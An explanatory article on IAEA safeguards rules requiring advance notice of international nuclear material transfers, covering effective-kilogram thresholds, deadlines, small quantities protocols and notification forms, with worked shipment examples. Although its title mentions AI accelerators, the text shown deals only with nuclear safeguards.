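# Advance Notice of International Nuclear Transfers under IAEA Safeguards, and What the Same Notice Would Require for AI Accelerators

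## What are comprehensive safeguards agreements, and why do they cover shipments between states?

A comprehensive safeguards agreement is a treaty between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. The state keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, reports them to the IAEA, and lets inspectors check the reports against the material. Nuclear material often crosses borders because one country may mine uranium, another enrich it, a third make it into fuel and a fourth run the reactor. The agreements therefore include rules on international transfers, one of which requires states to tell the IAEA about larger shipments in advance.

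### The treaty and the model text

The obligation comes from Article III of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and treats every other party as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains that each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Article III's second paragraph forbids all parties, including the five, from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or using it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Supplier states coordinate their export procedures under that paragraph through the Zangger Committee. Its 39 members, including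 China, Russia and the United States, signed a paper on the subject for the treaty's 2026 review (Reaching Critical Will, *Working papers*).

Article III is short and does not specify the mechanics, which are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is a model and binds nobody by itself. Most of its paragraphs open with some version of "The Agreement should provide that". Each state concludes its own binding treaty with the IAEA, in which the model's paragraphs become articles, often with the same or nearly the same numbers. Paragraph 14, for instance, deals with material that a state withdraws from safeguards for a military use the NPT does not prohibit, such as submarine fuel. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) refers to "an Article 14 arrangement" in describing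 Australia's talks with the IAEA about nuclear-powered submarines.

The state's central commitment under INFCIRC/153 is to accept safeguards on all source material (natural and depleted uranium, thorium) and all special fissionable material (plutonium, enriched uranium, uranium-233) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. Ore still in the mine is not covered. Once the ore has been processed into concentrate, the state mostly has to report exports and imports. The full procedures begin when the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Safeguards end when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too diluted to matter or practically impossible to recover, or when another state takes responsibility for it.

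In return, the IAEA must request only the minimum information it needs, protect commercial secrets, and avoid hampering international trade in nuclear material. The limit on hampering trade shapes the rules on shipments more than the other two.

The model agreement is written for every country, so it cannot set the forms and deadlines for a particular fuel plant. Each safeguards agreement therefore provides for a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, usually with a general part for the whole state and an attachment for each facility. The state and the IAEA aim to bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. They can revise these arrangements later without amending the agreement, but only if both consent.

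### How the accounts work

Every state with a comprehensive agreement must run a national system to account for nuclear material. A state authority, or a regional one such as Euratom in the European Union, collects figures from nuclear plant operators and sends them to the IAEA. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of this system, to avoid duplicating it, and to check its findings with independent measurements.

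The IAEA depends heavily on what state authorities report, because on most days when a container leaves a plant, no inspector is present. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of just over two each. The figure for 2025 was nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

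The basic unit of the accounts is the material balance area, an area inside or outside a facility where the operator can determine how much nuclear material crosses the boundary in each transfer and, when the procedures call for it, how much is inside. The size of an area depends on how accurately the operator can draw up its balance, so a reactor may be a single area, while a large processing plant may need several. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the IAEA can account for what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

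Within each area, the accounts list material by batch, which is a portion that the operator handles as one unit and describes by a single set of specifications or measurements. A batch can be loose powder or a group of separate items, such as fuel rods. The entry for enriched uranium gives the weight in grams of the total uranium and of the fissile isotopes it contains, while the entry for natural uranium can be in kilograms.

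When the amount of nuclear material in an area changes, the operator records an inventory change. Increases include imports, domestic receipts and plutonium produced in a reactor, while decreases include exports, domestic shipments, waste and accidental losses. The state authority must send these entries to the IAEA in an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or was established. The report identifies each batch and gives the date, the area the material came from and the area or recipient it went to.

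From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, counting and measuring what is actually there. The state then reports a material balance, whose core is one subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening physical inventory + increases − decreases) − closing physical inventory

The expression in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present. Plants that handle powders and liquids normally get small non-zero results because no measurement is exact. Under INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification work in each material balance area is a statement of this result and its limits of accuracy.

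### One shipment in two books

That calculation works for one area at a time, which causes a problem with exports. Suppose a fuel plant in state A holds 10,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, and a reactor site in state B holds 5,000 kilograms of the same material. On 3 March the plant ships 2,000 kilograms to the reactor site and removes it from its records. The shipment arrives on 20 April, and the reactor site then adds it to its own records.

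| Date | Book in state A (kg) | Book in state B (kg) | Both books (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 March to 19 April | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| 20 April | 8,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 |

For seven weeks, 2,000 kilograms of uranium, containing 80 kilograms of uranium-235, are in neither state's books. For planning, the IAEA sets a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. That is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb after further enrichment.

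Suppose inspectors visit both sites in early April and find 8,000 kilograms in state A and 5,000 in state B, matching the books in each place. Material unaccounted for is zero in both. It would still be zero a year later if the shipment had vanished on the way, or if state B had received it and never reported it. A loss between two areas shows up only when someone compares the export entry in one book with the import entry in the other.

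Within a single country, the state authority can match each shipment with its receipt because it receives both entries. When a shipment crosses a border, neither state's authority sees the other's accounts, and the confidentiality rule in INFCIRC/153 stops the IAEA from passing them along. Only the IAEA routinely holds both sets of reports, so it must do this matching, called transit matching.

The reports also come late. State A's entry for 3 March is due in Vienna by 30 April, ten days after the uranium arrives. State B's entry for 20 April is due by 30 May. Even if both states meet their deadlines, the IAEA could wait up to 88 days from dispatch before it can match the two entries. With only these reports, it might not learn of the shipment until after the uranium had arrived and the containers had been opened. An advance notice reaches the IAEA while the uranium is still in state A's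 plant. It also gives the quantity, destination and approximate arrival date, so the IAEA can notice if the import report is missing.

One of the two states is legally responsible for the uranium throughout the seven weeks when it is in neither inventory. Responsibility passes from the exporter to the importer at a point the two agree on, and no later than when the uranium arrives. Countries that the shipment merely passes through or flies over do not become responsible for it.

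### Three kinds of agreement

Both states in the example had comprehensive agreements, as most states do. Of the 190 states for which the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, five had voluntary offer agreements and three had agreements limited to specified items. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives a later count of 191 states with agreements in force at the end of June 2025. The extra state is most likely North Korea, which has an agreement but has not admitted inspectors since 2009.

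The number of states with comprehensive safeguards agreements is still growing slightly. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, only four states without nuclear weapons lacked one at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan, which has not joined the NPT. Guinea and Somalia brought their agreements into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That should raise the total to 184. In June 2026, Equatorial Guinea was the only NPT member of the four still without an agreement in force, although the IAEA's Board of Governors had already approved a text.

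A state with little or no nuclear material can conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures in its comprehensive safeguards agreement. In mid-2025, the IAEA counted 86 states with a protocol based on the revised standard text and 13 with one based on the original text. The original text suspends even the initial report on a state's nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for those 13 states, and it may have no opening inventory for one of them when a shipment arrives there.

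The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Article III does not oblige them to accept safeguards on their own material, but each has offered some civilian facilities, from which the IAEA selects a few for inspection. Material that a non-nuclear-weapon state exports to one of the five may therefore go to a site the IAEA never visits, and the IAEA's accounting of it may end at the border. Paragraph 94 of INFCIRC/153 sets a separate rule for this case.

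India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific agreements. These follow an older IAEA document, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 of 1968, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The agreements cover particular facilities and materials, typically those a foreign supplier provided on condition that they be safeguarded, and the nuclear material produced in those facilities. A country can therefore have both safeguarded and unsafeguarded reactors, and the IAEA does not account for all of the country's nuclear material.

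The older system is stricter on exports, though. Under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, safeguarded material may not leave the state until the IAEA is satisfied that one of several conditions is met, such as that it has arranged safeguards in the receiving country. Under INFCIRC/153, the state instead notifies the IAEA of what it intends to ship. The IAEA may inspect the material, but the shipment goes ahead on schedule either way. One plausible reason for the change is that the drafters expected most trading partners to have comprehensive agreements of their own, so that material leaving one state's accounts would enter another's without the IAEA having to hold the shipment. The arrangement therefore depends on accurate reporting by both states.

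### Paragraphs 91 to 97

The rules on international transfers take up seven consecutive paragraphs of the model agreement. The effective kilogram in the table is a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment.

| Paragraph | Subject | Rule in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Responsibility | The exporting state answers for the material until the importing state takes over, on arrival at the latest. |
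| 92 | Export notice | The exporting state tells the IAEA in advance of any intended transfer above one effective kilogram, including small shipments to the same state that together pass that amount within three months. |
| 93 | Inspection before export | The IAEA may identify, measure and seal the material before it leaves, but may not delay the transfer. |
| 94 | Confirmation | If IAEA safeguards will not apply to the material in the receiving state, the exporter arranges for that state to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility. |
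| 95 | Import notice | The importing state tells the IAEA of an expected arrival above the same threshold, no later than the day it takes responsibility. |
| 96 | Inspection on arrival | The IAEA may inspect the consignment when the recipient unpacks it, but may not delay the unpacking. |
| 97 | Special reports | A state reports without delay if unusual circumstances, including a significant hold-up on the way, lead it to believe that material is or may be lost. |

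## Which shipments must be notified in advance?

Under paragraphs 92 and 95 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state must give advance notice of any export or expected import of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. It must also give notice of smaller shipments that total more than one effective kilogram within three months, if they all go to the same state or all come from the same state.

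The export rule covers "safeguarded nuclear material", meaning material already in the IAEA's accounts for that state. The import rule is broader and covers material "required to be subject to safeguards". Fuel from a plant in the United States or Russia that the IAEA has never inspected still requires an import notice, because it comes under safeguards when it enters the receiving state.

The five nuclear-weapon states use the same threshold voluntarily. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition), they told the IAEA they would report, at least ten days ahead, planned exports of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes. This commitment excludes natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium meant for non-nuclear uses.

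### How to calculate effective kilograms

A threshold in ordinary kilograms would not work, since a kilogram of plutonium matters far more to a weapons programme than a kilogram of natural uranium. Paragraph 104 therefore gives four formulas:

- **Plutonium:** weight in kilograms.
- **Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more:** weight in kilograms × enrichment².
- **Uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, which includes natural uranium:** weight in kilograms × 0.0001.
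- **Depleted uranium at 0.5 percent or below, and thorium:** weight in kilograms × 0.00005.

Enrichment is the combined weight of uranium-233 and uranium-235 divided by the total weight of uranium. That total excludes other elements, such as the oxygen in an oxide or the fluorine in a fluoride. Enrichment here is a fraction, so 5 percent is 0.05.

Squaring the enrichment makes each kilogram of uranium-235 count for more in more highly enriched uranium. Multiplying the uranium's weight by its enrichment once gives the amount of uranium-235, and multiplying by enrichment again scales that amount by how enriched the uranium is. A kilogram of uranium-235 therefore counts as 0.93 effective kilograms in uranium enriched to 93 percent, but only 0.05 in uranium enriched to 5 percent. This makes physical sense because 93 percent uranium is ready for use in a weapon, while 5 percent uranium would first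 need much more enrichment.

The table compares one effective kilogram of each material with the significant quantity that the IAEA uses for planning.

| Material | Mass equal to one effective kilogram | Significant quantity | One effective kilogram as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 13% |
| Uranium-233 (pure) | 1 kg | 8 kg | 13% |
| Uranium at 93% | 1.16 kg | 25 kg of uranium-235 (27 kg of uranium) | 4% |
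| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 25 kg of uranium-235 (125 kg of uranium) | 20% |
| Uranium at 5% | 400 kg | 75 kg of uranium-235 (1,500 kg of uranium) | 27% |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 10 t | 100% |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or below) | 20 t | 20 t | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 t | 20 t | 100% |

The threshold is much stricter for material usable in a weapon without further enrichment. A state must give notice before it ships more than about one twenty-third of a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 93 percent. It can ship a full significant quantity of natural uranium without notice if it sends no more nuclear material to the same country within three months.

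The significant quantity changes abruptly at 20 percent enrichment but the effective kilogram does not, so the rule, measured in significant quantities, is stricter just below 20 percent than at 20 percent. Uranium at 19.75 percent, a common grade for research reactor fuel, reaches one effective kilogram at 25.6 kilograms, which is only 7 percent of a significant quantity. Between about 0.75 and 1.33 percent, a range that can include uranium recovered from spent fuel, one effective kilogram contains more than a significant quantity, which is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. For example, ten tonnes of uranium at 0.9 percent contain 90 kilograms of uranium-235 but do not exceed the threshold.

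### Three items from the fuel trade

The weights below are typical for a fuel assembly in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, and for two standard steel cylinders. The cylinders carry uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. It is about 67.6 percent uranium by weight. A full 48Y cylinder holds roughly 12,500 kilograms of it, and a full 30B cylinder roughly 2,280 kilograms.

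| Item | Uranium | Enrichment | Calculation | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel assembly | 460 kg | 4.5% | 460 × 0.045² | 0.93 |
| 48Y cylinder | 8,450 kg | natural | 8,450 × 0.0001 | 0.85 |
| 30B cylinder | 1,540 kg | 4.95% | 1,540 × 0.0495² | 3.8 |

A single full 30B cylinder of uranium at this enrichment always needs a notice because it contains about 76 kilograms of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity. A single 48Y cylinder of natural uranium does not need one.

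The fuel assembly in the table falls just below the threshold. With 460 kilograms of uranium, it would pass at an enrichment of about 4.66 percent, so an assembly of the same design at 4.95 percent (1.13 effective kilograms) would need a notice. Few commercial deliveries are this close to the threshold, because a power reactor usually takes dozens of assemblies at a time. Sixty of the assemblies in the table total 56 effective kilograms.

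The same assembly is well above the threshold after use. Spent fuel from these reactors is roughly 1 percent plutonium, or about 4.6 kilograms for this assembly, and each kilogram of plutonium counts in full toward the threshold. A country could therefore import one fresh assembly without notice but later have to give notice before sending it abroad for reprocessing.

### Several small shipments

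Suppose a fuel plant exports one of these assemblies on 10 January and another to the same country on 1 April. Each is 0.93 effective kilograms and together they are 1.86, so the exporting state must notify the IAEA. Two 48Y cylinders of natural uranium shipped on those dates would also require notice, because they total 1.69. An assembly and a cylinder would total 1.78. On a plain reading, the rule covers that case too, since it adds up effective kilograms without requiring the material to be of one type.

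The model agreement refers to "a period of three months" without tying it to calendar quarters, so the natural reading is a moving three-month window. If the count restarted each quarter, an exporter could send one assembly on 30 March and another on 2 April without having to give notice of either.

If the plant planned both shipments from the start, the notice should come before the January shipment, because the rule applies to an intended transfer made by successive shipments. It is less clear what happens when the customer orders the April assembly in February. By then the January assembly has left, so the IAEA can no longer inspect it before export. The model agreement has no special procedure for this case.

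An exporter can stay outside the rule by spacing out its shipments. If it sends the assemblies on 10 January, 15 April, 20 July and 25 October, no two shipments fall within the same three-month period. Over the year, 83 kilograms of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity, would leave the country without any advance notice.

Spacing out shipments helps an exporter less with weapon-usable material. An exporter sending just under one effective kilogram every three months would need about two years to move a significant quantity of plutonium, and almost six years for uranium enriched to 93 percent. For natural uranium, two shipments three months apart would be enough, though natural uranium also needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

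Splitting shipments among countries avoids advance notice without any wait, because the rule adds up only shipments to or from the same state. A state could buy one assembly from each of four countries in the same week, importing 3.7 effective kilograms in total, without owing advance notice under paragraph 95. The four exporters wouldn't owe advance notice either. This looks like a bigger gap than the three-month limit, because all the material ends up in one place.

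However, neither method keeps a shipment out of the accounts, because every export and import must still appear in an inventory change report, whatever its size. The IAEA does lose the chance to inspect or seal the material before it leaves, and the early warning that a shipment is on its way.

### Smaller shipments and less processed material

Inventory change reports have no minimum quantity, although states may combine very small amounts, such as analysis samples, into one entry if their Subsidiary Arrangements allow it. A ten-gram shipment of plutonium needs no advance notice, but both states must report it afterwards if both have comprehensive agreements in full operation. Iran's unreported import of natural uranium in 1991 was also far below one effective kilogram.

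Paragraph 34 has separate rules for uranium and thorium at an earlier stage of processing. Under paragraph 34(c), that stage ends when the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The natural uranium hexafluoride in a 48Y cylinder is past this point. Uranium ore concentrate, often called yellowcake, usually hasn't reached it, but a state has to check the composition and purity of the particular concentrate.

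Below that line, paragraph 34(a) requires a state to report the quantity, composition and destination of any material containing uranium or thorium that it exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state, directly or through another country. Paragraph 34(b) requires it to report the quantity and composition of imports from any country. Neither rule has a quantity threshold, so a state must report even a single drum of concentrate. The export rule does not cover concentrate that goes to a nuclear-weapon state and stays there. This is a large exception because some of the main uranium customers are in those states.

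Paragraph 34 sets no deadline either. In its guidance to states, the IAEA says it prefers reports within 30 days after the export or import. So a mine can ship hundreds of tonnes of uranium in concentrate and report it afterwards, while a plant that ships 11 tonnes of natural uranium as hexafluoride must give notice beforehand.

Neither part of paragraph 34 covers material traded for specifically non-nuclear purposes, such as making ceramics or alloys. States that have also concluded an additional protocol, an agreement giving the IAEA wider access to information and places, must report this trade once a year if it exceeds ten tonnes of uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium. Exports are totalled over the year for each receiving state, while imports from all countries count together, so the import rule, unlike paragraph 95, leaves no gap for a buyer with several suppliers. The duty to report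 ends once the material is in its final non-nuclear form.

Some sensitive goods are outside all these rules because they are not legally nuclear material. Neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel, may be usable in a nuclear explosive, but the IAEA's Statute does not list them. Since 1999 the IAEA has monitored international transfers of both in separated form, partly through information that states volunteer. A state with an additional protocol also does not have to notify the IAEA before exporting listed nuclear equipment. It reports those exports within 60 days after the end of each quarter.

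### Exempted material

Under paragraph 36, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt three kinds of material from safeguards: gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium used in measuring instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear use, and plutonium with more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which is useful as a heat source and unsuitable for weapons.

Paragraph 37 allows exemptions for any use, up to a limit on the total exempted in the state at one time. The limits are ten tonnes for natural uranium and for depleted uranium above 0.5 percent, and twenty tonnes each for depleted uranium at or below 0.5 percent and for thorium. Each of these masses equals one effective kilogram.

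The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium combined is one kilogram, calculated differently from an effective kilogram. Plutonium counts by weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as weight × enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as weight × 5 × enrichment², with enrichment written as a fraction. At 5 percent enrichment, the limit is therefore 80 kilograms of uranium, a fifth of the 400 kilograms that make one effective kilogram.

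The export rule applies only to safeguarded material, so exempted material could have become a loophole. The model agreement requires a state to put exempted material back under safeguards only when it will be processed or stored together with safeguarded material. The IAEA's guidance extends this requirement to exports that involve a change of ownership, and the IAEA wrote to states about this in July 2000. The state first records the material's return to safeguards as an inventory change, then exports it like any other safeguarded material, with advance notice if the amount is large enough. Depleted uranium used as shielding in a shipping container needs no further reporting when the container crosses a border but keeps the same owner.

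### States with small quantities protocols

The paragraph 37 limits also set the most nuclear material a state can have and still keep a small quantities protocol. The version of the protocol that the state has accepted determines how much of the duty to give notice still applies.

| Rule in the model agreement | No protocol | Revised text (2005) | Original text (1974) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on less processed uranium and thorium (34(a) and (b)) | Applies | Applies; annual report allowed | Applies; annual report allowed |
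| Responsibility during transfer (91) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Export notice, inspection before export and confirmation of receipt (92 to 94) | Applies | Suspended | Suspended |
| Import notice and inspection on arrival (95 and 96) | Applies | Applies | Suspended |
| Later reports on exports and imports of purer material | Within 30 days after the end of the month | At least once a year | At least once a year |

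These rules are likely to have different numbers in an actual agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) explains that these states' agreements omit paragraph 24 of the model, on suspending older safeguards agreements. The import notice in paragraph 95 of the model is therefore in Article 94 of their agreements.

The suspensions are less serious than they look, as long as the state is actually within the limits. More than one effective kilogram of any single material would exceed them. A full 30B cylinder of uranium enriched to 4.95 percent is about 19 times the limit for plutonium and enriched uranium. Even one fuel assembly, which is below the threshold for advance notice, is nearly five times the limit. According to the IAEA's guide, a state must tell the IAEA in advance that it will exceed the limits. Once it does, the protocol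 stops operating and all the rules on transfers apply.

A state with a protocol can still exceed one effective kilogram by combining materials, because each material has its own limit. For example, it may hold eight tonnes of natural uranium and ten tonnes of depleted uranium, which together make 1.3 effective kilograms. If these arrived together from one country, a state with the revised text would have to give notice of the import, while a state with the original text would only have to include them in its annual report.

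Because the original text also suspends inspections, the argument that these states have little to ship depends on what they themselves report. The number of states with the original text fell from 31 at the end of June 2020 (Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 2022) to 13 in mid-2025. Belize, Brunei, the Maldives, Saint Lucia and Sudan all amended their protocols in 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

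## When must the notice arrive, and what must it say?

An exporting state must notify the IAEA after the parties conclude the transfer contract, and normally at least two weeks before the plant prepares the material for shipping. An importing state must give notice as early as possible, and no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. Paragraphs 92 and 95 of the model agreement set these limits, but both allow the IAEA and the state to agree on different procedures, so a particular country may have other deadlines.

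### Why the export deadline depends on packing

The two-week notice period ends the day the plant starts packing, even if the shipment leaves much later, because inspectors can identify and measure the material much more easily before packing. While a 30B cylinder of enriched uranium hexafluoride is still in the plant's storage yard, an inspector can weigh it and measure the enrichment through the steel wall with a radiation detector. For transport, workers lock the cylinder into a protective outer shell called an overpack. An inspector who arrived after that would have to ask them to open the overpack, and the IAEA is not allowed to delay the transfer.

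Suppose a plant packs its cylinders on 15 March, but the next ship leaves on 17 April. If notice were due two weeks before departure, the state could wait until 3 April, 19 days after workers had closed the overpacks.

The model agreement does not define "prepared for shipping". The phrase most naturally means the moment when workers place a cylinder in its overpack or load fresh reactor fuel assemblies into transport containers.

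A state can give notice only after the parties conclude the contract. Until they sign, the buyer, the quantity and the dates can all change, and the IAEA would receive early notices of many sales that never took place. Fuel contracts often cover deliveries over several years, but the notice must include the packing date, so the state can't give notice of a delivery until the plant has scheduled it.

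### The deadlines in the Subsidiary Arrangements

The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017) is the template for the detailed arrangements with each state. Its rules on transfers date from March 1974, and each has a code number.

| Code | Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6.1 | An export of more than one effective kilogram | The notice reaches the IAEA two weeks before packing. |
| 3.6.2 | Several smaller exports to one state that together pass the threshold within three months | If the plant packs everything together, one notice arrives two weeks before packing. Otherwise, each lot needs two weeks' notice. |
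| 3.6.3 | An import of more than one effective kilogram | The notice reaches the IAEA at least seven days before unpacking. |
| 3.6.4 | Several smaller imports from one state that together pass the threshold within three months | The notice arrives at least seven days before the first unpacking. It can cover the later shipments, or each can have its own notice seven days before unpacking. |
| 3.6.5 | A delay in packing, dispatch, transfer of responsibility or unpacking | The state tells the IAEA as soon as possible. |

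The notice must reach the IAEA by the deadline, whereas an inventory change report only has to be sent by its deadline.

The seven-day limit for imports applies in addition to the limit in paragraph 95, so in practice the state must meet the earlier of the two. A note in the template requires the state to send the notice no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material, regardless of when it plans to unpack. Responsibility passes on arrival at the latest, so a buyer cannot store unopened containers for months and have its state report them only a week before opening them.

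In its guidance to states, the IAEA words the import deadline differently, as "not more than seven days" before unpacking. Read literally, this would allow notice one day before unpacking but not two weeks before. That contradicts paragraph 95, under which the state should give notice as early as it can. The wording is almost certainly a mistake, and states should follow the template's wording, "not later than seven days". The IAEA states in the foreword that the guidance has no legal status.

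The rule on smaller exports can require two notices for the two fuel assemblies in the earlier example. If the plant packs one on 10 January and the other on 1 April, the first notice must arrive by 27 December and the second by 18 March. If the plant packs both in January and stores one until April, one notice is enough.

Code 3.6.2 also helps with the harder case, in which the customer orders the second assembly only in February. The rule applies to shipments that the state expects to exceed one effective kilogram in total, and in January the state had no reason to expect this. After the February order, it expects the total to exceed that threshold and can still give two weeks' notice of the April lot, in time for an inspection.

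### Short notice and delays

A state may give shorter notice if meeting the normal time limit would delay the shipment or the unpacking. It gives this notice by cable, telex or telephone and sends the completed form afterwards. The state does not need the IAEA's consent, and the template sets no minimum number of days.

However, the shorter notice must still give the IAEA enough time to act. The IAEA has to tell the state about this kind of inspection at least 24 hours before the inspectors arrive, and they may have to travel from another country. A telephone call the evening before packing would therefore usually be too late.

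This exception follows from the principle that safeguards should not delay trade, but it weakens the two-week rule. A state whose plants often take urgent orders could repeatedly give the IAEA only a few days to prepare and still comply.

If a date is postponed, the state must tell the IAEA as soon as possible and give the new date if it knows it. If there is a significant delay during the journey, the state must immediately send the special report described in paragraph 97. The template does not specify how many days make a delay significant. A two-day delay would surely qualify if nobody could locate the truck, but almost certainly not if a ship was waiting for a berth.

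Code 3.6.5 covers only delays. If a plant decides to pack earlier than planned, the two weeks are presumably counted back from the new date. The state then has to send a corrected notice in time or rely on the exception for short notice.

### An export from contract to unpacking

Suppose an enrichment plant in state A sells eight full 30B cylinders of uranium enriched to 4.95 percent to a fuel plant in state B. Both states have comprehensive safeguards agreements in full operation and use the template's deadlines. The cylinders contain 12,320 kilograms of uranium, or about 30 effective kilograms, so both states must give notice. The companies sign the contract on 15 January and plan the delivery as follows:

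- **15 March:** The enrichment plant packs the cylinders in overpacks.
- **17 March:** Trucks take them to a port in state A.
- **12 April:** The ship unloads them in state B, which takes responsibility for them at the port.
- **14 April:** They reach the fuel plant.
- **26 April:** The fuel plant unpacks them.

The table lists the messages that follow from this plan. The IAEA sends the two announcements of inspectors only if it decides to inspect.

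| Message | From | To | Last permissible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export notice | State A | IAEA | Must arrive by 1 March |
| Reply on whether the IAEA intends to inspect before export | IAEA | State A | Immediately after the export notice arrives |
| Announcement of inspectors for 15 March | IAEA | State A | 14 March, at least 24 hours before they arrive |
| Import notice | State B | IAEA | Must leave by 12 April and arrive by 19 April |
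| Reply on whether the IAEA intends to inspect on arrival | IAEA | State B | Immediately after the import notice arrives |
| Announcement of inspectors for 26 April | IAEA | State B | 25 April, at least 24 hours before they arrive |
| Inventory change report on the export | State A | IAEA | Must leave by 30 April |
| Inventory change report on the import | State B | IAEA | Must leave by 30 May |

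State A can give notice at any time in the six weeks or so between 15 January and 1 March. If each state waits until its own last day, the IAEA will hear about the shipment from state A six weeks before it hears from state B.

The deadline for the import notice depends heavily on where responsibility passes. If the two states had agreed that state B would take over when the ship was loaded in state A on 20 March, state B would have had to send its notice for the same shipment by that day, more than three weeks earlier than in the original plan. By choosing the handover point, states also decide, perhaps unintentionally, how early the importer must notify the IAEA.

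The seven-day limit matters when the buyer wants to unpack the material soon after it arrives. If the fuel plant wanted to unpack the cylinders on 15 April, the day after they arrived, the import notice would have to reach the IAEA by 8 April. The ship would still be at sea then, and state B would not take responsibility for the cylinders until four days later.

If the companies signed the contract as late as 5 March and kept the packing date of 15 March, state A could give at most ten days' notice of the export. If waiting the full two weeks would delay the shipment, state A could telephone the IAEA once the contract was signed and send the form afterwards.

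Now suppose that on 9 April the shipping company reports engine trouble and expects to reach port on 16 April. State A has told the IAEA that responsibility will pass on 12 April, so it must report the delay as soon as possible. State B must do the same if it has already sent its notice. If it has not, its deadline for sending the notice moves to 16 April, but the notice must still arrive by 19 April because the unpacking date has not changed.

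If the shipping company instead lost contact with the ship, a special report would be due immediately. According to the IAEA's guidance, either state can have this duty, so both might have to report.

### The two forms

State A uses the export form in Code 7.1, and state B uses the import form in Code 7.2. Each form has ten fields, labelled (a) to (j). The table shows how the two states might complete the forms for the eight cylinders under the original plan.

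| Information | Export form | Import form |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | (a) 12,320 kg of uranium, including 610 kg of uranium-235 | (a) Same as export form |
| Composition | (b) Uranium hexafluoride, solid, 4.95% enriched | (b) Same as export form |
| Number of items | (c) 8 | (c) 8 |
| Containers | (d) 30B cylinders in overpacks that can take seals; shipment number | (d) 30B cylinders in overpacks |
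| Other state | (e) State B, fuel plant | (e) State A |
| Transport | (f) Truck and ship | (f) Ship and truck |
| Packing | (g) 15 March, cylinder yard of the enrichment plant | No field |
| Dispatch | (h) 17 March | No field |
| Arrival | (h) 14 April, at the fuel plant | (h) 12 April, in state B |
| Transfer of responsibility | (i) Port in state B; (j) 12 April | (g) Port in state B, 12 April |
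| Unpacking | No field | (i) Cylinder store of the fuel plant; (j) 26 April |

The template does not give reasons for the individual fields, but most clearly help the IAEA decide whether to inspect and what to bring.

The quantity and composition entries show how important the shipment is for safeguards and what an inspector should find. The chemical and physical form affects which instruments inspectors choose. The IAEA can later compare the figures with those in the inventory change reports.

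**Items and containers.** Inspectors can check the number of items and use it to estimate how long their work will take. The export form also covers any features that would allow sealing, so that inspectors can bring suitable seals. The import form omits these features, since inspectors may only need to check existing seals on arrival.

**Other state and transport.** The exporter names the receiving state, and the importer names the shipping state. The IAEA needs both to match the two notices and to add up smaller shipments between the same two countries. The form goes further than paragraph 95 of the model agreement, which does not require the importer to name the shipping state. Knowing the means of transport helps the IAEA judge how long the journey should take and whether a delay is unusual.

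The most important entries for an inspector are the date and place of packing on the export form and the date and place of unpacking on the import form. Under paragraph 76 of the model agreement, inspectors checking a transfer have access to any location that the state names in its notice as the place of packing or delivery. State A's entry for field (g) therefore gives them access to the cylinder yard. It also identifies the material balance area whose inventory will fall when the cylinders leave.

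**Dispatch and arrival.** The IAEA can tell from these dates how long the material should be in transit and when to expect the import in state B's accounts. The arrival dates on the two forms can differ even when both are correct, because the exporter gives the date the material reaches its destination and the importer gives the date it enters the country. In the example, the cylinders enter state B on 12 April and reach the fuel plant on 14 April.

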